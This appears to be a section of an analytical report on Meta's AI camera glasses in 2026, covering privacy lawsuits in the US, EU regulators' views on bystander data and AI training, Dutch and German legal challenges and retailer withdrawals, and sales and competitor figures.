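Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, described a 230-page class action on 24 September, almost certainly the same complaint. It combines wiretapping claims with claims that the glasses themselves are defective. In California, a design is generally defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiffs also have to show that the defect harmed them.

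Glasses that take a picture nobody asked for could reasonably be called defective. It is harder to call them defective for sending a picture to reviewers as Meta's policy allows, because they are then working as Meta intended. Product-defect law also developed mainly around physical injuries, and a judge may doubt that it covers embarrassment or lost privacy.

Sellers, writing for the insurance trade, noted that insurers were narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI. The choice between a privacy claim and a defect claim could therefore affect which policy pays, if any. This probably matters little to a company as large as Meta, but a smaller maker of camera glasses might struggle to pay for its own defence.

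### The claim over children's photos

Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and his son sued Meta in early September, together with Jeremy Wahl of California and his daughter. They allege that Meta took children's photos from Facebook and Instagram to build face recognition for the glasses, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, which draws on WIRED's report. They also accuse Meta of harvesting biometric data from photos to train generative models, including its image generator, Emu.

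On 7 September, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) reported the same accusation about Facebook and Instagram photos. The two articles probably describe the same suit.

The plaintiffs want $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation and $1,000 for each negligent one, the amounts set by Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. That law, which was also behind Facebook's earlier settlement over photo tagging, requires written consent for a scan of someone's face geometry and lets people sue without proving they lost money. Under a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation, but total damages could still be enormous if a court approved a large class.

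The parents' hardest task is to connect the photos to the glasses. The NameTag database in the phone app could receive faceprints from Meta, but no outsider has shown that it received any. The parents would need internal records showing that Meta made faceprints from children's photos, or at least enough evidence to persuade a judge to order Meta to hand them over.

The claim about Emu would require the court to decide whether training an image generator involves a scan of face geometry in the legal sense, since a generator can learn what faces look like from millions of photos without keeping a separate faceprint for each person. Wahl and his daughter may also need another legal basis, because the Illinois act generally protects people in Illinois and California has no close equivalent that lets individuals sue.

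Meta told WIRED that the suit was "without merit and misrepresents" its work, and that it had been transparent about how it uses people's information to build AI. AV Club treats Meta's earlier payments in Illinois and Texas as proof that the company had been caught. Those settlements show that biometric claims can be expensive for Meta, but they aren't findings that it broke the law.

### Recordings without "Hey Meta"

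In October, owners complained on internet forums that their glasses had begun recording conversations without permission after a software update. Meta told Gizmodo that it had fixed the problem but didn't explain the cause, Yildirim reported.

An owner has since sued in federal court in California, alleging that his glasses recorded several conversations when he hadn't said the words that start the assistant. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes the case as another proposed class action. It is unclear whether he blames the same update.

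His wiretapping argument could be stronger than Canady's, because a person who hasn't called the assistant isn't sending Meta a message. But wiretapping laws generally require intent. Meta already admits in its privacy notice that the glasses sometimes start by mistake, and it can argue that a software error wasn't deliberate. The plaintiff could answer that Meta knew about these mistakes and kept some of the recordings anyway. How long Meta took to detect the accidental recordings, and what it did with them in the meantime, may matter more than why the glasses started.

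### The senators' letters

Members of Congress have so far pressed Meta mainly by asking questions. On 17 March, Democratic senators Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the plan for face recognition. In the letter, published by Markey's office (2026), they warned that the glasses could capture thousands of people and instantly link their faces to names and workplaces. They asked how Meta would get consent, handle biometric data, test for bias and prevent misuse, and gave the company until 6 April to reply, according to Biometric Update. They also acknowledged that face recognition might offer "real benefits for blind and visually impaired users".

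The senators asked what Meta would do if it went ahead with the system, unaware that core parts of it were already in the company's public app.

Wyden and Markey sent a broader letter on 29 October, accusing Meta of launching a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy" of wearers and the people around them. They said Meta had done so despite identifying risks to bystanders and vulnerable people before its first glasses went on sale in 2021. "Tailor-made" is an unfair description, since many people use the glasses for music and phone calls. The claim about 2021 is more serious, because if Meta's staff had described the danger in advance, the company would find it harder to present covert filming as the unforeseen behaviour of a few customers.

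Yildirim reported that the senators asked whether Meta had carried out detailed human-rights checks and safety tests before the release, how it had judged the privacy risks, and which safeguards it now had. They also objected to Meta keeping pictures to train AI, because someone could leak or misuse them for as long as Meta stores them. Meta had introduced an opt-out from picture storage five weeks before the letter, but this only partly answers the objection because storage remains on by default.

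*Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) gives 25 November as Meta's deadline to respond. There was no public sign of an answer in early December. Gizmodo called the letter an inquiry in its headline, which overstates its power. Two senators writing on their own can't force a company to reply, whereas a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

The privacy groups that protested against NameTag had also appealed to the government, sending their March letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and the leaders of important congressional committees, EPIC reported.

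### State laws and California's bill on recording lights

Most of the state laws that apply to the glasses predate them. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. In those states, a wearer who secretly records one may be breaking the law even if the recording light is working. Illinois and Texas also restrict faceprints. Illinois lets individuals sue over violations, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

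California Senate Bill 1130 is aimed more directly at camera glasses. State senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced it on 17 February 2026, almost five months before Meta began disabling the camera on glasses with damaged lights. PPC Land reported that the bill would make it a crime to disable the indicator light on a wearable recording device used inside a place of business, or to sell technology for doing so. Repeat violations would carry penalties of up to $10,000.

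SB 1130 was still a proposal when PPC Land described it in July, and it is unclear what happened to it afterwards. California's legislature had until 31 August to pass bills in its two-year session, and the governor had until the end of September to sign or veto them. By December, the bill had therefore either become law or died. If it died, a supporter would have to introduce it again.

A law like this would be most useful against people who sell the modification. Meta's grounds for suing them are uncertain, and a specific offence would give prosecutors a much simpler case. It would be harder to prove who disabled the light on a particular pair and that somebody used that pair inside a business. Because the law would apply only inside businesses, it would help a shop assistant or a massage worker, but not a woman filmed in a park.

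The bill also would not cover questions to the assistant, because on most models the light stays off by design when a user asks one, so no one has tampered with it.

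## European regulators and courts, August to December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, covers any recognisable picture or voice and gives rights to the person recorded, whoever owns the camera. A bystander can rely on those rights without proving that someone intercepted a conversation or that an advertisement was misleading. When a stranger films someone in a supermarket, it is harder to say whether the stranger, Meta or both must respect those rights.

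European regulators gave a fairly clear opinion in October 2026. In November, an Amsterdam court heard a request to halt sales of Meta's glasses, but it had not announced a ruling by early December.

### Who answers for a recording

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. One recording can have several controllers. For example, a wearer decides to film a street, and Meta decides to train AI on a picture that the wearer showed the assistant.

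Data protection law exempts private individuals who act for purely personal or household reasons, such as parents photographing a birthday party. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained on 13 October how this household exemption applies to glasses. According to its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the exemption covers a wearer who shares a video only with a friend or relative, or who uses translation privately. It doesn't cover someone who posts the video on a public account or films for professional or political purposes. That wearer becomes a controller and has to meet all the law's requirements, including telling people about the recording.

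The board wants authorities to read the exemption narrowly and cites three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. One concerned a Swedish parish worker's web page about her colleagues, and another concerned a Latvian man's YouTube video of police officers. The third, Ryneš, is harder to reconcile with the board's examples. František Ryneš published nothing, but the court ruled in 2014 that the exemption didn't apply to him because his home security camera also covered the public footpath outside.

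A tourist who films a busy square for her husband also records a public space, but she chooses when to film, whereas Ryneš's camera ran all the time. The board leaves such cases to individual assessment. The "super-sensing" glasses that Meta was reportedly testing would be much closer to Ryneš's camera, so their wearers could find it harder to rely on the exemption.

The exemption protects only the wearer. The GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means of recording. In the board's main example, which closely resembles Meta's assistant, a company that analyses a picture with other people in it to answer a wearer's question is a controller. The table applies the board's reasoning to four situations.

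| What the wearer does | Does the wearer answer under the GDPR? | Does the company answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a video to one friend | Usually not | Only for its own use of the video |
| Posts a video of strangers on a public account | Yes | For its own use of the video |
| Films as part of a job | Yes | For its own use of the video |
| Asks the assistant about the surroundings in private life | Usually not | Yes, if other people are in the picture |

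Hamburg's data protection authority had reached a compatible conclusion in September. PPC Land reported that the authority considers wearers, as well as Meta, legally responsible for getting bystanders' permission. Both therefore seem to be responsible, each for their own part.

A man who secretly films a woman and keeps the video to himself may still argue that his purpose was personal and that the GDPR therefore does not apply. The board pointed out that criminal law can apply even where the GDPR does not. In September, Paris prosecutors announced several investigations into the filming of women in the street without their consent, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026).

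### The duty to inform strangers

The EDPB concluded that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate to inform non-users", as SmarterArticles quoted it. Meta can't put up a sign for people who walk past a wearer, as a shop with security cameras can at its door, and it doesn't know who they are or how to reach them. The EDPB also concluded that current recording lights leave many bystanders unaware that they are being recorded.

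The board also wrote that companies "should not rely on the users' actions to meet their own GDPR obligations". This undermines Meta's habit of answering privacy worries with advice to wearers. Even if a wearer stops filming when somebody objects, Meta still has its own duty to inform people about what its assistant does with their picture.

The EDPB chair, Anu Talus, said warnings should be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". The board's suggestions include lights that work in many lighting conditions, an audible shutter click, spoken commands, phone alerts for people who want them, and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. Meta had already rejected a loud shutter sound as impractical. It would welcome more distinctive frames even less, because Meta and EssilorLuxottica have built the business on glasses that look normal.

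Besides informing people, a controller needs a legal basis for using their data. One basis is consent, but the board thinks a company could hardly get valid consent from strangers, and it rules out asking after the recording. Another is "legitimate interest", which requires a company to have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people recorded don't outweigh it.

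The last step depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. Someone who knows that a guest is wearing AI glasses might expect the assistant to analyze a picture of the saucepan, but is unlikely to expect Meta to train a model on it. The board therefore wrote that legitimate interest would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training on bystanders' data. This means Meta could lawfully use a picture to answer a question but break the law by training on the same picture.

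These are opinions, and a court could disagree. Rijo (2026) noted in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that the board called its eight-page statement preliminary, and that the statement named no manufacturer and bound no company. But the board's members are the authorities that enforce the GDPR, so Meta would be unwise to dismiss the statement. France's authority, the CNIL, had launched its own action plan after a survey revealed public concern, and had pushed for this joint European approach, according to its *Smart glasses*.

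None of this is of much practical help to people who don't know they were recorded. The GDPR lets people request their data, object to its use and complain to a regulator, but they first need to know that the data exists and who has it. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs the German organisation HateAid, told Soares, "The first hurdle is: Do you know that you are filmed?" Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, said it is very hard to prove that a company used a particular person's data to train AI. Even people who find a video of themselves online have few options, according to EenVandaag's Dutch report *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026).

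### How the Dutch dispute grew

The dispute became most serious in the Netherlands. In August, De Telegraaf reported that people with smart glasses had secretly filmed hundreds of women on beaches, in supermarkets and at erotic parties. Members of a closed Telegram group shared the footage widely, according to NPO Radio 1's *Moet de 'gluurbril' verboden worden?* (2026). Unlike women filmed by pick-up artists, who at least see the man's face, the women in these videos might never learn that the videos exist.

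A man was also caught filming women near the toilets at a festival in Rotterdam, and several music venues banned the glasses in response. DutchNews dated the incident to August in one article and to the previous year in another. Offlimits, a foundation that helps victims of online abuse, said it was assisting hundreds of women who had been filmed without their consent (Quell, 2026, *Hans Anders to stop selling camera glasses over privacy concerns*). Some of them may be the same women as in De Telegraaf's report.

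These are large numbers for a product that few Dutch people own. *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026) reported that Dutch customers had bought several thousand pairs in about a year. A few men could be responsible for most of the footage, and some of it may come from other brands or countries, so the numbers don't show that a large share of owners are voyeurs. But they make Meta's earlier statement that "small numbers of users" misuse its products less reassuring.

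On 22 September the Dutch data protection authority (AP) warned that people who film others with camera glasses usually may not simply share or publish the images. People who appear in the background by chance also have rights, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). DutchNews reported that everyone in the picture must give permission, but the AP's "usually" is more accurate because the GDPR allows exceptions, including for journalism.

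The Consumentenbond, the main Dutch consumer association, found a weakness in Meta's August update, which is supposed to stop a recording when the wearer covers the LED. *Hans Anders pulls Meta's Ray-Ban glasses from Dutch and Belgian stores* (Constantin, 2026) describes a video test in which the association used a sticker that hid the LED from the front but let in light from the side, and the glasses kept recording. The result suggests that the glasses detect a cover by measuring how much outside light reaches a sensor, so a partial cover can go undetected. The independent test that TechRadar reported in September found that the update worked, but it evidently didn't include every kind of cover.

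### Hans Anders stops selling the glasses

Hans Anders, one of the largest Dutch optician chains, took Meta's Ray-Bans out of its Dutch and Belgian shops at the start of October, after the newspaper AD reported on strangers filming people, especially women. The chain suspended sales indefinitely and would wait for the debate and any political decisions before reconsidering, according to Dagblad010's *Hans Anders schort verkoop Meta-bril op om 'publieke discussie'* (2026). Several reports said only that it had stopped selling the glasses.

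The decision probably cost the chain little. Its spokesperson said it had sold only "limited numbers" of the glasses, which started at €419. Its parent company, Nexeye, has 776 shops in five countries but had never offered the glasses in Germany, Austria or Sweden. The suspension was still awkward for Meta, which depends on opticians to make cameras in glasses seem normal. The online retailer Wehkamp also paused sales.

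Meta replied that its glasses "continue to be very popular" and that users can't turn off the recording light. That is true for photos and videos, but on most models the light doesn't come on when a wearer asks the glasses a question about the surroundings.

Members of the Dutch parliament wanted to ban the glasses, but the cabinet said in September that it saw no reason for a general ban and preferred other restrictions. Reports differ on whether parliament wanted to ban selling the glasses or wearing them. A sales ban would let people who already own a pair, including blind people and holidaymakers, keep wearing them on the street, while a ban on wearing them would make that an offence.

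### The advice of 19 November

On 19 November, after examining six models of AI camera glasses, the AP advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use for now, Soares reported. It also urged cafés, festivals and other venues to ban them in their house rules. In June, the G7 countries' privacy regulators had observed that such glasses were already banned in exam rooms and courts in several countries (G7 DPAs, 2026).

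The words "for general use" seem to leave room for people with a particular need, such as blind wearers. A venue's own rules are stricter unless the venue adds an exception.

The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom wanted firmer action and published its criticism the same day in *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* ("Regulator leaves peeping glasses on the market despite safety risks", 2026). The complaint is understandable, because if the glasses are risky enough for the AP to advise against buying them, it seems odd to make shoppers and café owners deal with the consequences.

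The law may partly explain the AP's restraint. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's data protection authority normally leads GDPR cases against it, and other national authorities can act alone only in limited circumstances. But the AP also said that an outright ban was not the solution, so limited powers can't be the full explanation.

### What the claimants want in Amsterdam

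Offlimits and The Firewall, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against large technology companies, sent a formal demand to Meta and EssilorLuxottica on 29 September. The Firewall announced that they wanted the glasses off the market for as long as people could use them to film secretly. They also wanted Meta to stop processing recordings of people who had not explicitly consented. Meta didn't reply before the deadline. On 13 October, the day of the EDPB's statement, the two foundations and the Consumentenbond asked a court for a hearing date, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor de rechter* (2026).

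The hearing took place in Amsterdam on 26 November and covered two cases against Meta and EssilorLuxottica. Both are summary proceedings, which Dutch courts use for urgent disputes. The judge can order provisional measures within weeks but doesn't settle the dispute for good, and the losing side can appeal.

The claimants asked the court to halt Dutch sales, require changes to glasses that people already own, and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Their lawyers argue that the glasses breach Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent, Darroch reported. They say the recording light is inadequate because people often can't see it and wearers can easily cover it. They also argue that Meta commits an offence by using the footage for AI.

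The criminal law argument has an obvious weakness, because the wearer, not Meta, secretly films in the changing room. The claimants have to persuade the judge that selling the glasses is itself unlawful, probably by arguing that Meta could foresee the filming and did too little to prevent it. De Telegraaf's report and the sticker test both help their case.

Some of their public statements go further than the evidence. In The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, Eric Smit wrote that Meta had designed the product to violate people's rights, and asked why else it would hide the lens. Meta more likely hid it because few people want to wear a visible camera on their face. Smit also wrote that Meta immediately uploads the pictures and sound to its cloud, which isn't true of an ordinary video that stays on the wearer's phone.

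### Meta's defence

Meta's lawyers told the court that anyone determined to misuse a product can do so, and that Meta takes measures against misuse. They argued that a ban would harm the "overwhelming majority" of users, who bought the glasses for legitimate reasons, and would solve nothing because many other companies sell similar glasses. Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026) reported these arguments. Meta also said that it had not designed the glasses for secret filming, and that a ban was a matter for politicians or the regulator, according to Gore-Langton (2026), *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*.

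The point about other companies is the least convincing. It is a fair reason to doubt that banning one brand would protect many women, but it doesn't make Meta's own conduct lawful. The comparison with other products depends on how easy the misuse is. A kitchen knife can't be made useless for stabbing, but Meta could make its glasses harder to misuse by making the light brighter, adding a sound or making the cover detection harder to fool.

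Meta has a stronger argument when it says that a court shouldn't decide this. Many judges would hesitate to take a popular product off the market after a single hearing in summary proceedings, when the cabinet and the data protection authority both oppose a general ban. The claimants can answer that courts exist to protect people whose rights are at risk now, and that neither politicians nor regulators have stopped the filming.

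The demand about AI training may have a better chance than the sales ban. Meta can't blame wearers for the training, because Meta alone decides how to train its models, and the EDPB had just written that such training would be very hard to justify. Blind wearers and other owners would also still have working glasses under such an order. Meta denies that it trains AI unlawfully on European recordings (El Khyat, 2026, *Meta's AI glasses could be banned from sale in the Netherlands*). The judge may also want evidence of which recordings Meta uses, and outsiders have very little.

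It is unclear which models the case covers. Press reports describe the glasses that Meta developed with Ray-Ban, and the file name of the September demand mentions Ray-Ban and Oakley. If the judge limited an order to those brands, Meta could argue that the order didn't apply to the own-brand glasses it launched in June, even though their camera and light are much the same. A ban on any Meta glasses that can film covertly would avoid this problem, but the parties would then argue about what "covertly" means.

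The Firewall originally expected a decision on 10 December, according to the timeline in its *Stop de Meta AI bril*. Later reports gave 24 December as the deadline. An order would apply only in the Netherlands, but groups in other countries could cite it in their own cases.

### The complaints in Germany

In August, the German organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against the management of Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, and called for a German sales ban on one Ray-Ban Meta model. A criminal complaint asks prosecutors to investigate. It isn't a charge, and prosecutors can drop it.

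HateAid can draw on a promising German law, which prohibits the sale of cameras and microphones disguised as everyday objects if they are specially meant for secret recording. In 2017 Germany's network agency used an earlier version of it against a talking doll called Cayla. The agency declined to ban Meta's glasses because their light warns people. HateAid's survey casts doubt on that reasoning, since most adults didn't recognise the light as a recording signal. So does Hamburg's finding that the 2025 Ray-Bans take pictures for the assistant with the light off.

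On 24 November, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public could breach privacy law, and began proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising, Soares reported.

This approach turns the wearer's responsibility into an argument against the seller: if a customer can break the law by posting an ordinary holiday video with strangers in it, that is important information the shop should give when selling a €400 camera. The case is much less ambitious than the Dutch one. A win for vzbv might lead to clearer warnings on the box and more careful advertisements, but the glasses would stay on sale and bystanders would benefit only indirectly.

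On 2 September, Hamburg's state parliament adopted a motion calling for a ban on smart glasses on the city's public transport and in its swimming pools. A ban is easy to justify in swimming pools, where people are barely dressed and few need a camera. On trains, it would also affect blind passengers who use the glasses to read station names.

### The plan to change the GDPR

On 21 October the Council, which represents the EU's member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments to the EU's data rules. The changes could make it easier for companies to justify training AI on bystanders' data, which regulators were telling them would be hard to do. Soares described two relevant changes.

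The first would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. Companies such as Meta could then spend less effort arguing that training counts as a legitimate interest. The change alone wouldn't settle whether a bystander's rights outweigh that interest, which was the EDPB's main doubt. Regulators could still decide that people filmed without their knowledge had no reason to expect the footage to be used for training. But they would be applying a law that openly favours AI training, and Meta's lawyers would surely use that in their arguments.

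The second concerns the right to object. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right, so a company would have to stop using someone's data for AI training whenever that person objected. The Council replaced this with a reference to Article 21 of the GDPR, under which people object on grounds relating to their own situation and the company can continue if it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb said the Council's text would allow companies "to continue training without obstacles". This is somewhat exaggerated, since Article 21 is still an obstacle, though a smaller one than the Commission had proposed.

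The change would most help people who know that Meta has their data, such as wearers and their families. Making the right to object unconditional would do little for a stranger on a beach, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to. Bystanders would get more protection from a rule against companies training on pictures of them by default.

The European Parliament must also agree before the Council's position can become law, and the final text could restore the unconditional right. For now, the existing GDPR applies to the questions and pictures that Meta has been collecting from European users for AI training since May.

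### The call for a common approach

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated EU position on smart glasses, citing face recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Consumer groups have raised similar concerns in *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*, a letter published by BEUC, their European umbrella organisation.

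The five governments have a practical reason to want a common position, because without one the same pair of glasses could be legal to sell in Cologne and banned an hour's drive away in the Netherlands. All five also belong to the Council, whose position on AI training could weaken the protection of the bystanders they are worried about. The two policies are in tension but not strictly contradictory, because a government can want AI companies to have more data and still want brighter recording lights.

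Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, was more relaxed. At a meeting of EU ministers around the start of December, she said the glasses could benefit medicine and disabled people but still had to comply with EU law and respect fundamental rights. She said safeguards were needed but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

Virkkunen is right that the rules already cover a lot. According to the EDPB, the GDPR requires Meta to inform bystanders and makes it hard to train AI on their pictures. But enforcement is weak. By early December, no European authority was known to have ordered Meta to change its glasses under the GDPR, and the most concrete pressure in the Netherlands had come from newspapers, campaigners and an optician.

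## Sales, competitors and glasses without a camera

Sales of AI glasses were still growing after June 2026, but much more slowly. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from the glasses almost doubled in the second quarter. In the third, the first full quarter with the $299 models on sale, its revenue from wearables rose only 20 percent. The lower price may still have brought in new buyers, but neither Meta nor EssilorLuxottica has published a sales figure for Meta Glasses alone, or for the Adventurer and Fury.

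### What the published figures count

The table draws on EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) and *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026), EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), and Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The shipment estimates come from the research firm Omdia.

| Period in 2026 | What the figure counts | Result | Change from a year earlier | Time with Meta Glasses on sale |
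|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | EssilorLuxottica's revenue from AI glasses | Not published | Almost doubled | Eight days |
| January to June | AI glasses shipped worldwide, all makers | 4.2 million | Up 127% | Eight days |
| January to June | AI glasses shipped by Meta | 3.4 million | Not published | Eight days |
| July to September | EssilorLuxottica's revenue from AI glasses and Nuance Audio hearing glasses | €486 million | Up 20% | Whole quarter |
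| July to September | Revenue of Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division | $443 million | Down 6% | Whole quarter |

The strong results for the first half of the year therefore say almost nothing about the $299 price. Ray-Ban and Oakley models made up nearly all of those sales, including the slimmer Ray-Ban Optics frames, which went on sale in April from $499. (Omdia counts shipments, so its total may also include some Meta Glasses that were on their way to shops before launch day.)

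Third-quarter revenue is a poor guide to the number of pairs sold, because a cheaper pair brings in less money. If every buyer paid $379 in the summer of 2025 and $299 a year later, revenue growth of 20 percent would mean 52 percent more pairs sold. The true figure could be higher if many people bought discounted old stock, or lower if many chose the $499 frames. But 52 percent would still be far below the 127 percent growth in worldwide shipments that Omdia found for the first half of the year.

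Nuance Audio makes the quarters harder to compare, but it probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Reuters, in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, reported that growth in Ray-Ban Meta sales had itself slowed since earlier in the year. Some people who would otherwise have bought Ray-Ban Metas may have bought an Adventurer instead, which would have hurt Ray-Ban without reducing the number of people wearing Meta's cameras.

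Growth was also bound to slow because sales in the second half of 2025 were so high. Omdia's figures imply that all makers shipped about 1.85 million AI glasses in the first half of 2025. EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million in the whole year, so if the two counts are comparable, it sold over 5 million between July and December. The company's chief executive, Francesco Milleri, warned analysts on 28 July that the second half of 2025 would be hard to beat, according to Radiocor's *Essilux*.

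### Did the lower price bring in new buyers?

Milleri said on the same call that the companies wanted to reach a new customer who was more sensitive to price, perhaps younger and interested in technology. To show that the plan worked, the companies would have to publish how many buyers had never owned AI glasses, or how many would otherwise have bought a Ray-Ban.

Milleri also reported an excellent July, the first full month with the new line on sale. He was talking about the whole group, so his remark doesn't show that early sales of the Adventurer were strong.

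The $299 price probably attracted some new customers without starting a second boom. Growth of 20 percent is still healthy for most products, and the range had been on sale for only one full quarter, so calling the line a failure would go too far.

The backlash may have reduced Meta's and EssilorLuxottica's sales, but there is little evidence that it did. EssilorLuxottica's shares had lost nearly half their value since reaching a record a year earlier, and analysts told Reuters that investors were worried about the company's governance as well as about privacy and sales expectations for smart glasses. Customers may not share those worries. The shares jumped 14 percent on 21 October, the morning after the company reported slower growth in wearables, because its ordinary eyewear had done better than expected.

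### What Meta and EssilorLuxottica earn

Reality Labs lost about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $4.6 billion in the second and $4.13 billion in the third. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put its accumulated losses at close to $88 billion as of the second quarter. Meta expects a loss of $18 billion to $19 billion for the whole year, which implies a fourth-quarter loss of roughly $5 billion to $6 billion.

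In the third quarter, the division spent roughly ten dollars for every dollar it took in. Its loss includes spending on virtual reality headsets and on research into products that may be years away, so dividing the loss by the number of glasses sold wouldn't show whether Meta loses money on each pair.

Glasses were the growing part of the business. Reality Labs' revenue fell because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets, and Output Lag reported that higher revenue from AI glasses offset part of the drop. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would slow its spending on virtual reality. The company expects Reality Labs' loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027, and Zuckerberg said the division should move toward profit after that.

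Meta can afford to wait. Its apps, including Facebook and Instagram, made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. That is about four times Reality Labs' loss.

Neither company publishes its margin on a pair, meaning what remains of the price after the cost of making and selling it. EssilorLuxottica said the glasses had reduced its operating margin in 2025, but its adjusted margin then rose from 18.1 to 18.6 percent in the first half of 2026, while revenue from AI glasses was growing rapidly. The glasses may have become more profitable, or the company's other products may have made up for them. The group's gross margin of 63.5 percent doesn't show which, because it covers everything from designer sunglasses to lenses for short-sighted children.

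It is also unclear how the partners divide the money. EssilorLuxottica's €486 million was worth about $545 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, more than Reality Labs' entire revenue from headsets and glasses. That is partly because the figure includes Nuance Audio and because EssilorLuxottica owns many of the shops. But much of what customers spend on Meta's glasses evidently passes through EssilorLuxottica's accounts. The two revenue figures can't be added, because each company may record money from the same pair.

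Wearables are still a small part of EssilorLuxottica's business. In the third quarter, they brought in 6.5 percent of its revenue and about €84 million of its roughly €620 million revenue increase.

### New countries and lower prices

In June, EssilorLuxottica promised more countries and more retailers before the end of the year. The Japanese release followed on 26 August.

EssilorLuxottica is also preparing to make more glasses. In June it agreed with trade unions to convert part of its factory in Agordo, northern Italy, to wearables, with production due to begin by early 2027. It made that decision before growth slowed. If unit sales rose by 20 percent in 2026, they would reach about 8.4 million pairs, well short of the 10 million a year that the company wanted to be able to make by December.

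The $249 Adventurer with a plug-in case arrived in October, too late to affect the third-quarter figures. The lower price could mean that the glasses were not selling well enough at $299, but it could equally be an ordinary Christmas offer. Fourth-quarter results will be a better test of whether price was holding buyers back, though the total will also include the new $449 Ray-Bans.

New restrictions could make the glasses less useful to people who already own them. On 5 October, Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban in selected places, including parks, beaches, schools, museums and health facilities, EconoTimes reported. The government gave no date for the bill. Australia's government has proposed restricting smart glasses in federal workplaces. Meta sells its own-brand glasses in both countries. Tourists would have less reason to buy a pair, even at $249, if they had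 to take them off at beaches and museums.

An EssilorLuxottica spokesperson told Reuters that the rules should protect people's rights, allow innovation and apply consistently across technologies. The call for consistency resembles Meta's comparison of the glasses with phones.

### Glasses without a camera

Reviewers in October tried the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera. Wearers can't use it to film a woman in a lift or send Meta a picture of a friend's kitchen, so it avoids the main complaint behind the "pervert glasses" nickname. But blind wearers also can't use it to have a label read aloud or to show a sighted volunteer the room.

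Glasses without a camera can still raise privacy concerns, because glasses that answer spoken questions record the wearer's voice. Wearers may also face the same suspicion, since people wary of Ray-Ban Metas won't necessarily know that one version has no camera.

The Audio came about three months after the summer backlash, which is very little time to design, test and manufacture a new pair of glasses, so the timing is weak evidence that Meta made it in response. Meta could have planned the model because a camera adds cost and weight, or because many people mainly use their glasses for music and calls.

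EssilorLuxottica was already selling Nuance Audio, glasses it makes without Meta that have a built-in hearing aid for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. Their speakers leave the ear open, as on Meta's glasses. EssilorLuxottica reported that by February 2026 it was selling Nuance Audio in 12 markets and through 15,000 shops and other outlets. An improved version, Nuance Audio Plus, followed in mid-September.

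Western University in Canada and Australia's National Acoustic Laboratories have each studied the hearing glasses, and EssilorLuxottica said the findings showed significant improvements in hearing performance. The claim deserves some caution because the company published it itself. Still, someone who wants glasses mainly to follow conversations has a reason to consider a product designed for hearing loss before paying Meta $20 a month for longer use of conversation focus.

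### The competitors

According to Omdia, Meta shipped 81.3 percent of AI glasses worldwide in the first half of 2026. All other companies together shipped about 800,000 pairs.

Google is probably the most serious challenger. It was due to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026, according to Reuters. Google has worked on them with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, which suggests it has also learned from Google Glass that people care how their glasses look. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought the launch gave EssilorLuxottica good reason to be cautious about its fourth quarter. They called the possibility of smart glasses disrupting traditional eyewear a "sword of Damocles" over the company.

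Snap's Specs are AR glasses that cost $2,195, more than seven times as much as an Adventurer and nearly three times the launch price of the Meta Ray-Ban Display. Few people choosing a first pair for music and holiday videos will compare them with Meta's. Snap's original Spectacles, released in 2016, had a ring of lights around the camera that turned while the wearer was filming, a far more obvious signal than Meta's 2-millimetre LED.

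When Meta launched its line, Apple was reportedly targeting late 2026 or early 2027 for its own glasses. That timing is unconfirmed, and the price and camera are still uncertain, so someone who wants glasses now has little reason to wait.

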